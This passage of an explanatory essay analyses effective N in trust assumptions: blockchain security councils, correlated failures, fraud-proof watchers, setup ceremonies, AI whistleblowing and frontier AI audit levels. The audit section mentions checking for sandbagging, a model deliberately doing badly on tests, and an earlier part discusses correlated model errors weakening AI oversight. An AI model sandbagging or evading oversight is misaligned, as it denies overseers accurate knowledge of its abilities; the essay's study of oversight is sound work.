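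Buterin counts absent and corrupt members alike as broken, but separating them can change the result. Suppose that each member is absent 9 percent of the time and corrupt 1 percent of the time, and that only theft counts as failure. A Stage 0 council can then steal only if at least four members are corrupt, which happens about 0.00003 percent of the time. At either stage, a thief could also exploit a bug while too few members are available to correct it. Such a shortage is about 14 times more likely at Stage 1, where a correction takes six votes out of eight instead of four out of seven. With these numbers, Stage 1 protects better against theft only if the proof system fails less than about 0.001 percent of the time, far below the 7.1 percent in Buterin's version.

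Buterin addresses the worry about slow councils by proposing that any single member could delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, giving the others time to return and vote. If the delay brought back every absent member, Stage 1 would protect against theft better than Stage 0 whenever the proof system failed less than about 0.6 percent of the time. The case against Stage 0 therefore depends partly on this rule and partly on how often members turn corrupt together.

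### When members fail together

Buterin calls his assumptions "very imperfect", partly because members may not fail independently. They could collude, or one attacker could coerce or hack them all in the same way. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to include it is to add a probability c that a single event breaks every member at once. If p is the committee's failure rate under independence, its total failure rate is c + (1 − c) × p.

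With c at 1 percent, the failure rate of the 4-of-7 council rises from 0.2728 percent to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002728, or 1.27 percent. The chance that broken members control the 6-of-8 council rises from 0.0023 percent to 1.00 percent. That chance is about 117 times lower than the 4-of-7 council's failure rate under independence, but only about a fifth lower with the common cause. Adding more members hardly helps, because the common cause breaks them too.

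Most shared weaknesses don't make every member fail. A clever phishing campaign or a confusing upgrade may only make each member somewhat more likely to fail. Statisticians often describe this with a beta-binomial model, in which the members' failure rate varies from one occasion to the next. The last column of the table keeps the average failure rate at 10 percent but sets the correlation between any two members at 0.1. If one member fails, the chance that any other given member also fails is then 19 percent instead of 10.

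| Chance that broken members control the council | Independent members | 1% chance that one event breaks everyone | Correlation of 0.1 between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 1.27% | 2.1% |
| 6-of-8 | 0.0023% | 1.00% | 0.28% |
| 9-of-12 | 0.00002% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

With a correlation of 0.1, the 6-of-8 council is about as risky as an independent 4-of-7 council. A higher threshold still helps, but it makes the council about 8 times safer instead of 117 times. Under either form of dependence, an estimate that assumes independence gives a far too low chance of failure for a large council. The error is largest for 9-of-12, the size and threshold of Arbitrum's council, where independence implies a failure chance of about one in six million.

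If a common cause breaks the whole council 1 percent of the time, Stage 2 is safer than Stage 1 whenever the proof system fails less than about 1.04 percent of the time, which good code could plausibly achieve. Without a common cause, the threshold is 0.0024 percent. The higher threshold supports Buterin's view that shared failures make Stage 2 more attractive than his chart suggests.

He says the same of Stage 1, but that depends on whether its outside members reduce the shared risk. If the same event is equally likely to break both councils, the crossover stays at 7.1 percent. Suppose instead that an in-house Stage 0 council has a 3 percent chance of total failure, and that outsiders cut this to 1 percent at Stage 1. Stage 1 is then safer unless the proof system fails more than about 60 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, Stage 1's benefit comes mostly from who its members work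 for, and little from the move from four votes to six.

### Evidence that independence fails

Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by vote. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

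Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as they would have if failures were independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Different programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Groups of three programs that voted still made fewer errors than a typical single program, but the gain was much smaller than it would have been with independent failures. The experiment used student programmers and only one problem, so its numbers do not transfer to a security council. But as with the programmers, council members who never speak to each other can still overlook the same subtle flaw in an upgrade.

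One response is to combine different kinds of safeguards. Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* recommends three proof systems: a mathematical proof, a certificate from a secure hardware chip, and fraud proofs. A result becomes final immediately if both the mathematical proof and the chip approve it. If only one does, the result must wait seven days and also win under the fraud-proof system. If each system failed independently 1 percent of the time, two or more would fail at once about 0.03 percent of the time. Systems this different probably share fewer bugs than programs written to one specification. But all three must apply the same rules for processing transactions, so one misreading of those rules could still make two of them fail.

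Members of committees that guard money also fail together in more ordinary ways. In March 2022, thieves stole roughly $600 million from the Ronin bridge, which connected the online game Axie Infinity to Ethereum. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators, and Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. The group that ran a fifth had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021, and nobody revoked the permission when the arrangement ended. Attackers who broke into Sky Mavis could therefore produce all five signatures. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not withdraw coins. If each validator had a 10 percent chance of failing independently, five or more of the nine should fail about 0.09 percent of the time, but at Ronin a breach of one company was enough.

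In February 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without stealing a key or bribing anyone. Bybit kept a large reserve of ether in a wallet that needed several people's signatures. The attackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, broke into a computer belonging to a developer of Safe, the wallet software, and altered the website on which Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer but approved a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet. More signers would not have prevented the theft if they had all relied on the same website.

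Recent losses suggest that such failures matter more than their number implies. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security Report* (2026) counts 67 incidents and about $764 million in stolen cryptocurrency for the second quarter of 2026. Bugs in blockchain programs caused 44 of the incidents, but 88.3 percent of the money was lost through compromised keys, signers and infrastructure. Hacken attributes 75.5 percent of the losses to North Korean attackers, so one experienced adversary is a common cause of failure across many committees. Hacken sells security services, and its figures cover thefts across the whole industry, so they do not give a failure rate for security councils. They are still a reason to doubt that buggy code is always the larger danger.

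Committees of AI models have the same weakness. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models that picked at random from the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

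If two of three models are wrong, a wrong answer wins the vote only if they both choose it. If they choose different answers, no answer has a majority, and a person can look into the disagreement. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

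Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure of similarity that corrects for the fact that accurate models agree more often because they are right. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models grading other models' answers tended to favour models similar to themselves. Both teams studied models available by early 2025, so their figures may not hold for newer ones, but the trend they found gives no reason to expect models to become more independent as they improve. Using models from three companies to check one another may therefore add much less protection than using three independent models would.

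### Finding the effective N

A committee's effective N is the number of members who could fail separately. To find it, a grader groups members who share something that could make them all fail, and counts each group as one. L2BEAT does this for ownership by treating all the addresses that belong to one entity as a single member, then finding the smallest number of entities that could reach the signing threshold. On Ronin, Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validators and needed one more signature, so the 5-of-9 rule amounted to 2-of-6 if the other five validators were separate. The forgotten permission reduced the number of entities needed from two to one.

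The same grouping shows who can block an action. Suppose five members of a 6-of-8 council work for the company that runs the rollup and three are outsiders. The council satisfies Buterin's condition for Stage 1, because the three outsiders can stop the company from imposing a false result. But the company needs to win over only one outsider to impose one, and it can block any rescue alone. Under L2BEAT's rule, this council has four entities, and the company can act with any one of the others, so the council falls well short of 75 percent of eight.

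Five questions help to find the groups:

1. Who owns or controls each seat? The grader should look beyond names to employers, parent companies and old permissions that nobody has cancelled. Pseudonymous members are a particular difficulty, because one person could hold several seats. The *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* suggest allowing no more than three of them. The same recommendations would let an organisation hold a seat through a wallet that any one of up to three people can use. That makes the seat less likely to be absent but easier to steal. If each of three keys has an independent 10 percent chance of theft, a thief can take the seat 27 percent of the time.

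2. Who pays the members, and who chooses them? Members who all depend on the rollup's operator for work may give way to the same pressure. In July 2026, nine of Arbitrum's twelve council members voted to replace a member from the firm Gauntlet, which was leaving, with one from the firm Cyfrin, as *Key Rotation* (2026) records. A council that picks its own replacements can fill a vacancy quickly, but it may also pick people who think as it does.

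3. Which software and devices do the members use? Bybit's signers had separate keys, but they reviewed transactions through one company's website. The grader should list the wallet program, signing device, operating system and cloud provider that each member relies on, and treat a shared one as a group.

4. Which courts and governments can give the members orders? L2BEAT asks for members who are diverse enough, possibly from different companies and jurisdictions, since one order could otherwise bind enough of them to act or to block. In April 2026, Arbitrum's council froze 30,766 ether linked to the theft from KelpDAO, another crypto project, as L2BEAT's *Monthly Updates* (2026) report. The freeze shows that the council can act in an emergency, but also that it has a power that a court might want to use. Some projects want to keep such control. Buterin said in February 2026 that some may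 never go beyond Stage 1, partly because regulators or customers require someone to have the final say, according to CryptoPotato's *Why Vitalik Buterin Says L2s Aren't Scaling Ethereum Anymore*.

5. How does each member learn whether an action is right? If everyone relies on one engineer's summary of an urgent bug, a mistaken or dishonest summary can mislead the whole council. The Arbitrum recommendations call for members who can assess threats and check remedies independently. Auditors who all work from documents that the audited company supplies have the same problem.

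Each answer usually groups the members differently, so one committee can have several effective Ns. For each group, the grader can estimate how often the shared event might occur and check what it would allow. If the eight members of a 6-of-8 council split evenly between two wallet programs, a flaw in one program makes four members fail. Four are too few to impose a false result, but more than enough to block a correction. If the members were instead split evenly among four programs, a flaw in one would allow neither.

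## When one honest party is enough

A 1-of-N system can survive a shared failure that would break a majority committee, as long as one member escapes the failure and is able to stop the harm. In an optimistic rollup, the honest party must catch a false result after somebody posts it, while in a trusted setup ceremony it must destroy a secret before anyone can misuse it.

### One watcher against a false result

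The operator of an optimistic rollup posts claims about the results of users' transactions to a program on Ethereum. On Arbitrum this happens about once an hour, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), which put the assets that Arbitrum, Base and Optimism secured in February 2025 at more than $30 billion. The program does not rerun the transactions, so it cannot detect a false claim. But the operator must also publish the transactions, and anyone with a copy can rerun them to check the claim.

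A watcher who gets a different answer has about a week to start a dispute. Repeating the whole computation on Ethereum would cost too much, so the two sides first narrow their disagreement to a single step. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, describe the procedure for a system that runs AI models, and rollups use the same idea:

1. Both sides put down a deposit. They agree on the state of the computer's memory at the start and disagree about its state at the end.
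2. The watcher states what the memory contained halfway through. Each state is represented by a fingerprint, a short number that changes if any part of the memory changes.
3. If the operator agrees with the halfway state, the error lies in the second half. Otherwise it lies in the first half.
4. They halve the disputed stretch again and again until one step remains. A side that misses a deadline loses.
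5. The program on Ethereum runs that one step itself. An operator caught cheating loses the deposit, and the watcher collects a reward.

Suppose a computation has eight steps and the operator cheats at step 6. The two sides agree about the state after step 4, disagree about the state after step 6 and agree about the state after step 5, so the false step must be step 6. That takes three rounds, and a computation of a billion steps takes about 30. Lying along the way does not help the operator, because a path from a true start to a false end must contain a false step, and repeatedly halving the disputed range always finds one.

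Until recently, few people could start a dispute. Users of OP Mainnet could not challenge invalid withdrawals until it launched fraud proofs in June 2024 (The Block, *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization*, 2024). On Arbitrum One, only validators on an approved list could submit fraud proofs until 12 February 2025, when the rollup adopted a new dispute protocol called BoLD. Arbitrum still advises other chains built with its software to adopt BoLD but keep a list. On those chains, N is the number of people on the list, and whoever writes the list chooses who could catch them cheating.

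Arbitrum limited participation to a list of approved watchers because, under the older protocol, hostile watchers willing to lose their deposits could delay correct results by disputing them, according to *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD. If each dispute takes a week and ten hostile watchers go one after another, a correct result waits ten weeks. BoLD puts a fixed limit on the total delay, which made it safer to let anyone act as a watcher.

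An attacker can also try to bankrupt the honest watcher. Donno (2024), in *Fraud proofs war*, explains that designers first expected one honest challenger to be enough, but an attacker can pose as many people and prolong disputes until the defender runs out of money. BoLD requires a large deposit, which keeps out defenders as well as attackers who lack the money, so Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* points to a contract through which people can pool their funds. A developer at Cartesi, another rollup project, argued in *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* that no existing design, including their own team's, met reasonable criteria. Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *The Dave fraud-proof algorithm*, claim that their method lets someone with a laptop and a small deposit defeat any realistic attack of this kind.

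Successful disputes appear to have been very rare on the large rollups, but that record is hard to interpret. Conway and colleagues expect no disputes in normal operation, because an operator who expects to lose a deposit for cheating will not cheat. But a rollup would also have no disputes if all its watchers had stopped checking, which would leave it open to theft.

### One participant who destroys a secret

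Some proof systems need a list of public numbers that somebody must calculate from a secret. Anyone who kept the secret could produce false proofs that pass every check. Ethereum needed such a list so that rollups could post their data more cheaply, and in 2023 it made one in the KZG ceremony, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, who devised the method.

The participants take turns. Suppose the list has two entries, both equal to a public starting value g. The first participant picks the secret number 3 and raises the first entry to the power 3 and the second to the power 3², giving g³ and g⁹. The second participant does the same with 5, giving g¹⁵ and g²²⁵, and the third with 4, giving g⁶⁰ and g³⁶⁰⁰. The combined secret is 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, which nobody ever had to write down. If the third participant destroys the 4, the other two cannot recover the 60 even by pooling what they know.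 Real secrets have about 77 digits, too many to guess, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the public list to the secret.

Each participant also publishes a proof that they know their number, that it is not zero, and that they changed the whole list consistently. The proof does not reveal the number. A zero would wipe out everyone else's contribution. Participants cannot prove that they destroyed their number because, as Wang, Cohney and Bonneau point out in *SoK*, people can always copy digital data before deleting it. But the honest participant protects everyone by deleting the number, whether or not anyone believes them. Nobody can later get it from that participant by bribery or hacking.

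The Ethereum Foundation (2024) counted 141,416 contributions over 208 days, the most for any setup of this kind at the time. Fewer people than that took part, because many contributions came from linked accounts that one person or group controlled. Extra secrets from the same source never weaken the result, but they add little protection.

A flaw in the ceremony's website could have exposed the numbers of everyone who used it. The organisers therefore set aside two weeks for contributors who used different software, hardware and sources of randomness. They recorded fourteen such contributions, including one that used a satellite and another that used exploding chemicals. Those fourteen probably raise the effective N more than several thousand extra contributions through the website would.

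Taking part in the KZG ceremony required about three minutes and a 7-megabyte file. A ceremony for the trading platform DeGate required 370 gigabytes of data and 14 hours of work from each participant, and it drew five contributions. Wang and colleagues compared more than 40 ceremonies against five desirable properties, such as being open to anyone and keeping a permanent record, and found none that had all five. In practice, all of them relied on a central coordinator who could turn contributors away, and some had not kept the records an outsider would need to check the result. In an open ceremony, though, a person who trusts none of the other participants can join and be the honest one.

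Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom, held one of the first such ceremonies in 2016, with six participants. One honest participant was enough to protect the secret, but any participant could have halted the ceremony. Later designs skip a participant who fails to respond. Protecting the secret did not make the system secure. According to the Electric Coin Company (2019), which developed Zcash, the research paper behind the setup included extra elements by mistake, and anyone with the ceremony's published record could use them to forge proofs and create counterfeit coins.

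Expert cryptographers and outside auditors had missed the flaw for years. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, found it in March 2018. He told a colleague, who confirmed it, and together they told the chief executive. The company took down the record, said it had been accidentally deleted, and kept the truth among four people until an upgrade removed the flaw that October. The company found no sign of counterfeiting. One of its checks was that no more coins had left the hidden accounts than had entered them, which would not detect counterfeit coins still inside.

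### What the honest party needs

A person who prevents harm in advance, like a ceremony participant, needs a place in the ceremony and a sound design. A person who has to catch harm after it starts needs six things:

1. **Access to the evidence.** If a rollup's operator withholds the transactions, an honest watcher has nothing to check. This is why optimistic rollups post their data to Ethereum.
2. **Standing to act.** The watcher must have the right to submit a challenge and enough money to see it through.
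3. **A fault that can be proved.** Two honest computers must always get the same answer, or every difference could be an innocent one. Conway and colleagues found that AI models fail this test by default. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. They had to replace the usual arithmetic with a version that gives identical results on every machine. Some faults leave nothing to prove. A mathematical proof can show that somebody followed the rules, but it cannot show that they withheld nothing or leaked no secret, as Nexus' *Honesty in Crypto* notes.
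4. **An adjudicator bound to act.** The program on Ethereum has to run the disputed step and accept the result. It has no discretion, although a majority of Ethereum's validators could keep the challenge from reaching it.
5. **Time.** The watcher must finish before the harm becomes permanent.
6. **A reason to look.** Checking costs money every day, and nearly every day it finds nothing.

The last condition is the hardest to design for. *Looking for Attention* (2025) notes that research on fraud proofs has mostly focused on making disputes fast and reliable, and that all of it assumes a watcher is already paying attention.

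### Does a larger N help?

Conway and colleagues give the usual argument for having many watchers. If each of N watchers fails with probability p, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is p^N. Even if p is one half, ten watchers all fail about 0.1 percent of the time. At the same p, a system that needed six honest watchers out of ten would fail about 62 percent of the time.

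In the formula, p is a fixed trait of each watcher. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, makes a similar objection to research on majority blockchains, where researchers ask how many dishonest participants a system can tolerate but not how much an attacker would gain by exceeding that number. Watchers respond to incentives too, and those incentives depend partly on how many other watchers there are.

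Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each of N watchers gains a benefit b if at least one of them checks, and checking costs c. A watcher who checks gets b − c for certain. A watcher who does nothing gets b unless all the others do nothing too. In a balanced outcome where everyone behaves alike, each watcher must be indifferent between the two, so the chance that the other N − 1 all do nothing must equal c/b. If each does nothing with probability q, then q to the power N − 1 equals c/b, and the chance that nobody checks is c/b to the power N/(N − 1). With a cost of one tenth of the benefit, this gives:

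| Watchers | Chance that a given watcher checks | Chance that nobody checks | Simple formula, with p fixed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 0.00000001% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | practically zero |

Under these assumptions, adding watchers makes the system less safe. But the chance that nobody checks never exceeds c/b, however many watchers there are, so a designer gains more by lowering the cost of checking or raising the benefit than by limiting the number of watchers. If checking costs a thousandth of the benefit, the chance that nobody checks stays below 0.1 percent for a group of any size.

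The model assumes identical watchers who cannot coordinate, but real groups are more varied. A large, open group is more likely to include an enthusiast who checks for fun or an exchange with a lot of money on the rollup. If everyone knows that one watcher always checks, the others can reasonably stop, and the chance that nobody checks falls to zero in the model. The system then depends on that watcher alone, so its effective N is 1.

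A second problem arises even with a single watcher. If the operator never cheats, checking is a waste of money, but if nobody checks, cheating pays. Conway and colleagues call this the verifier's dilemma and work out where it settles. Let C be the cost of checking, R the reward for catching a false claim, L the watcher's loss if one slips through, B the operator's gain from undetected cheating and S the operator's deposit. The operator then cheats with probability C/(R + L), and the watcher checks with probability (B + C)/(B + S). (Their theorem misprints the second denominator as R + S, but their proof has it right.)

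Suppose C = $1, R = L = $50 and B = S = $1,000. The operator cheats on 1 percent of claims and the watcher checks about half of all claims, so about 0.5 percent of claims are false and undetected. If the deposit S rises to $10,000, the operator still cheats 1 percent of the time, because that rate depends only on the watcher's payoffs. But the watcher now checks only 9 percent of claims, because a larger deposit deters the operator with less checking, and undetected false claims rise to about 0.9 percent. Raising the reward R to $950 cuts cheating to 0.1 percent and doesn't change the checking rate. These results assume players who calculate perfectly and face the same choice many times, so they are better for showing what each incentive affects than for forecasting actual rates.

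Bounties therefore help, but they pay only when somebody cheats. A watcher who lives on them earns nothing from a system that works.

Designers can pay watchers for their time instead, but then they need to know that the watchers are checking. Conway and colleagues use an "attention challenge", in which the operator publishes a scrambled version of a result before revealing it. Each watcher puts the result and their own account address into a formula, and must respond if the answer falls below a set threshold. Watchers cannot tell whether they must respond without knowing the result, and those who wrongly stay silent pay a penalty. If the chance of selection times the penalty exceeds the cost of checking, watchers who skip the check lose money on average. For a $0.001 AI computation, Conway and colleagues suggest a 0.1 percent chance of selection and a $1 penalty, which only equals the cost,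 so a real system would need slightly more. They estimate the added cost at $0.002 per request, which they call very low, though it is twice the cost of the computation.

The test shows that a watcher knows the result, but the watcher may have got it from someone else. Ten watchers could pass every challenge by paying one service to run the computation, which would reduce the effective N to 1.

Watchers with their own money at stake need no such test. Someone with $100 million on a rollup will spend a few thousand dollars a year to watch it, though they may still assume that somebody richer is already watching. Customers with small balances have too little at stake to check, and benefit from the watching only as long as the large holders stay.

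No number of watchers can make up for an unreliable adjudicator. If the adjudicator fails 1 percent of the time and each watcher fails half the time, the total risk is about 1.1 percent with ten watchers and still just over 1 percent with twenty.

### Honest insiders at AI companies

Employees of an AI company resemble a rollup's watchers in that one report could be enough to expose a problem. Hundreds of employees may be in a position to learn that the company has hidden a dangerous test result. Reporting a problem internally can work well when the employer cooperates, as it did with the Zcash flaw. Gabizon had the evidence, and the chief executive wanted the flaw fixed as much as he did. An AI company's management may be less willing to act on a report that would delay its next product.

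The main difference is that no program can prove whether a model is too dangerous to release by running one disputed step. Somebody has to weigh the evidence, so the safeguard is 1 of N for noticing a problem and often 1 of 1 for acting on it. Suppose that ten employees would each independently report a problem with a probability of one half, and that the regulator would act correctly on 60 percent of justified reports. A warning would succeed just under 60 percent of the time, and a thousand more honest employees would add almost nothing. Three independent bodies with the same 60 percent success rate, any of which could act alone, would raise the figure to about 94 percent. They would also be more likely than a single regulator to stop something harmless because of a mistaken report.

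A company can make allegations against it more like fraud proofs by making promises that outsiders can check. If it promises not to release a model until it has run a particular test and published the results, an employee can prove a breach with a dated log. A promise to release only safe models is much harder to check, because people can disagree about what counts as safe. Even with the more specific promise, the log can show only whether the company ran the test, not whether the test was any good.

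Insiders also face a much worse volunteer's dilemma. A report can cost them their career, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers. If the personal cost is half of the benefit they see in it, the chance that nobody speaks up is 25 percent with two witnesses and 46 percent with ten. If the cost exceeds the benefit, nobody speaks at all. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after press reports. Legal protection lowers the cost of speaking, and the main laws and proposals differ in whom they cover:

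| Law or proposal | Who is covered | What they can report | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported |
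| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees and some contractors, in any industry | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | No fixed deadline for the authority |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, as amended from January 2025 | Employees in any industry | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | No fixed deadline for the authority |
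| EU Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | Authorities must follow up and normally report back within three months |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses and serious dangers involving AI | The Labor Department would handle complaints of retaliation |

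California's Act is the most specific about AI but covers the narrowest group. An engineer outside the safety team who finds a hidden test result would have to rely on the state's general law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but may not cover conduct that is dangerous but legal. New York and Illinois cover more people and include dangers as well as crimes. The employee does not have to prove that the danger was real, but New York requires a reasonable belief that it was "substantial and specific", and Illinois requires a good-faith belief. An employer may still dispute that belief when the harm is a forecast about an unreleased model.

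Most of these rules protect people who report problems but don't require the recipient to act. The EU's deadline is the closest equivalent to a program that has to run the disputed step, though an authority can meet it by explaining why it took no action. If the authority doesn't act in time, the directive also protects an employee who goes public, which makes the public a second adjudicator. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission also gives people a financial motive to report, paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. These rewards cover a problem at an AI company only if it also involves misleading investors.

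Outside researchers face fewer threats to their careers but have less access. They can test a released product, but they have no access to the internal models or the tests the company left out, and a company can close their accounts for probing too hard. In March 2024, several hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour" that would protect good-faith safety testing from lawsuits and bans. A researcher who finds a clear example of dangerous behaviour may still struggle to prove it, because the same question can produce a different answer the next day and the company can change the model.

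When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, any researcher can rerun the test on an identical copy, which satisfies the conditions of access and proof. The time condition fails because people can download the weights within minutes, and no adjudicator can recall the copies. A rollup, by contrast, holds a doubtful result for a week before anyone can act on it.

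## Grading audits of AI developers

Outside auditors get access to a company's private models, documents and staff under a confidentiality agreement, then publish a conclusion. Everyone else relies on that conclusion because they cannot repeat the work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose such audits for the companies that build the most capable models. They grade the audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditors take on trust. Some of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that test AI models and would carry out these audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

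### One report, two honest parties

Suppose one auditor examines a company using only the models, documents and test results that the company supplies. The harm to prevent is a clean report on a company with a dangerous fault, which can happen if the company leaves out evidence of the fault, or if the auditor misses that evidence or keeps quiet about it. The public therefore relies on a 2-of-2 honesty assumption, in which the company must disclose honestly and the auditor must be honest, able and diligent.

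The company does not have to understand what it discloses, because the auditor supplies the judgement. This kind of audit helps when a company has misread its own test results, but does little when the company hides them. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect audits at their two lower levels to catch some mistakes but rarely fraud. The audit is also 2 of 2 for liveness, since the company can block it by refusing access and the auditor can block it by refusing the job.

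Adding auditors reduces the need to trust each auditor, but not the need to trust the developer. If three auditors each have an independent 60 percent chance of finding a fault, at least one finds it 93.6 percent of the time (1 − 0.4³). If all three rely on the same disclosure, and it includes the needed evidence only 80 percent of the time, the chance falls to 74.9 percent (0.8 × 0.936), and no number of auditors can raise it above 80 percent. A fourth auditor would raise it to 78 percent, while improving the disclosure from 80 to 90 percent would raise it to 84 percent.

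The table shows how much a clean report should reassure a reader who initially sees a 20 percent chance that the company has a dangerous fault. It assumes that auditors never raise false alarms.

| Arrangement | Chance that a fault becomes public | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor, complete disclosure | 60% | 9% |
| One auditor, disclosure complete 80% of the time | 48% | 12% |
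| Three auditors who all publish, complete disclosure | 93.6% | 2% |
| Three auditors who all publish, disclosure complete 80% of the time | 74.9% | 6% |
| Same three auditors, but the company publishes one report of its choice | 17.3% | 17% |

In the last row, the company can show the public a clean report unless all three auditors find the fault. The assumption about the auditors has changed from 1 of 3 to 3 of 3, so each additional auditor makes the public less safe. A clean report lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of a fault only from 20 percent to 17.

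A company that chooses its auditor can in effect choose its report. Suppose that nine of ten audit firms are diligent and one is lax. A company assigned an auditor by lottery gets the lax firm 10 percent of the time, but a company that knows the firms and wants an easy audit can hire the lax one every time. When companies choose, the public is safe only if all ten firms are diligent. The pool may also get worse over time, as strict firms lose business to lenient ones.

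### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues attach rough costs to their levels and call the estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditors can see | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Answers from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | The company's statements, largely at face value |
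| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All internals of every model; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, the hardware is sound, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
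| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Nobody has invented an evasion method that the designers never considered, and well-studied cryptography is secure |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code, and make a limited attempt to get past the system's safeguards. They can find dangers that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between a company's policy and its documents. They cannot find anything the company deliberately conceals, or abilities that take unusual skill to draw out. This is the 2-of-2 case, in which both the company and the auditor must be honest.

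At AAL-2, the auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests, so they do not have to rely on its account of them. They interview staff to learn whether the company follows its release procedure, and they compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one that customers use. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. But they still choose their samples from what the company shows them. If one of a company's fifty models is dangerous and the auditors examine ten at random, they have a one in five chance of picking it, but no chance if the company leaves it off the list.

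AAL-3 addresses the missing model. Auditors may examine any system or decision, and they use compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work the company reports. If the reported projects account for 97 percent of the capacity, any hidden training run must fit into the other 3 percent. The comparison only works if the auditors know about all the chips.

Brundage and colleagues state that AAL-3 assumes at least one honest and competent auditor, which makes it nominally 1 of N. They also expect a lead auditor to coordinate specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. If only one specialist examines the biological risks, the grade for those risks is 1 of 1, however many other specialists take part. The grade also depends on whether a specialist who finds a fault can publish over the lead auditor's objection. The paper provides for an oversight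 body that receives unredacted reports, but this would help a dissenting specialist only if the report includes the dissent.

Auditors at AAL-4 assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Chips report what software they are running, and inspectors destroy a sample of them to look for tampering. Several separately chosen audit teams with no shared dependencies each check the company, which guards against the common-cause failures that weaken other committees. Bounties encourage insiders to reveal unreported computing. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" assurance, with a possible agreement between the United States and China in mind. They think governments would probably have to take part.

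They considered AAL-1 achievable when they wrote in January 2026 and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, given some investment. They described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, with early and late 2027 as possible dates if heavy investment began soon. They give three reasons:

- **Completeness.** Auditors have to show that nothing important is missing, and small acts can have large consequences. Someone could switch off a safety feature or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.
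- **Secrecy.** The information that would reassure outsiders is often what a company or government most needs to protect. Arms inspectors face the same conflict. Cryptographic proofs can show that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data, but they still cost too much computing for routine use on large models. Engineers had tried joint confidential testing only on small models that were not in commercial use.
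- **Continuity.** A company can change a model in an instant, so a sound conclusion may be out of date within days. Audits would need automatic monitoring that notices changes and withdraws a certificate when its conditions no longer hold.

An audit can also be accurate about the systems it examined but misleading about the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor may approve the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company, or test a model before the company connects it to new tools. Two components can be safe separately but dangerous together, and good website security is not evidence that the company guards its model weights well. A trust assumption therefore has to specify which systems and dates a clean report covers.

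### Who pays the auditor

Payment affects whether a competent auditor reports honestly. Philanthropists and AI companies fund most of the organisations that assess AI models, according to Brundage and colleagues. A fee that does not depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, but auditors still know that they may lose the next contract if their report is harsh. Unpaid auditors have a similar worry, because they need the company's permission to see the next model.

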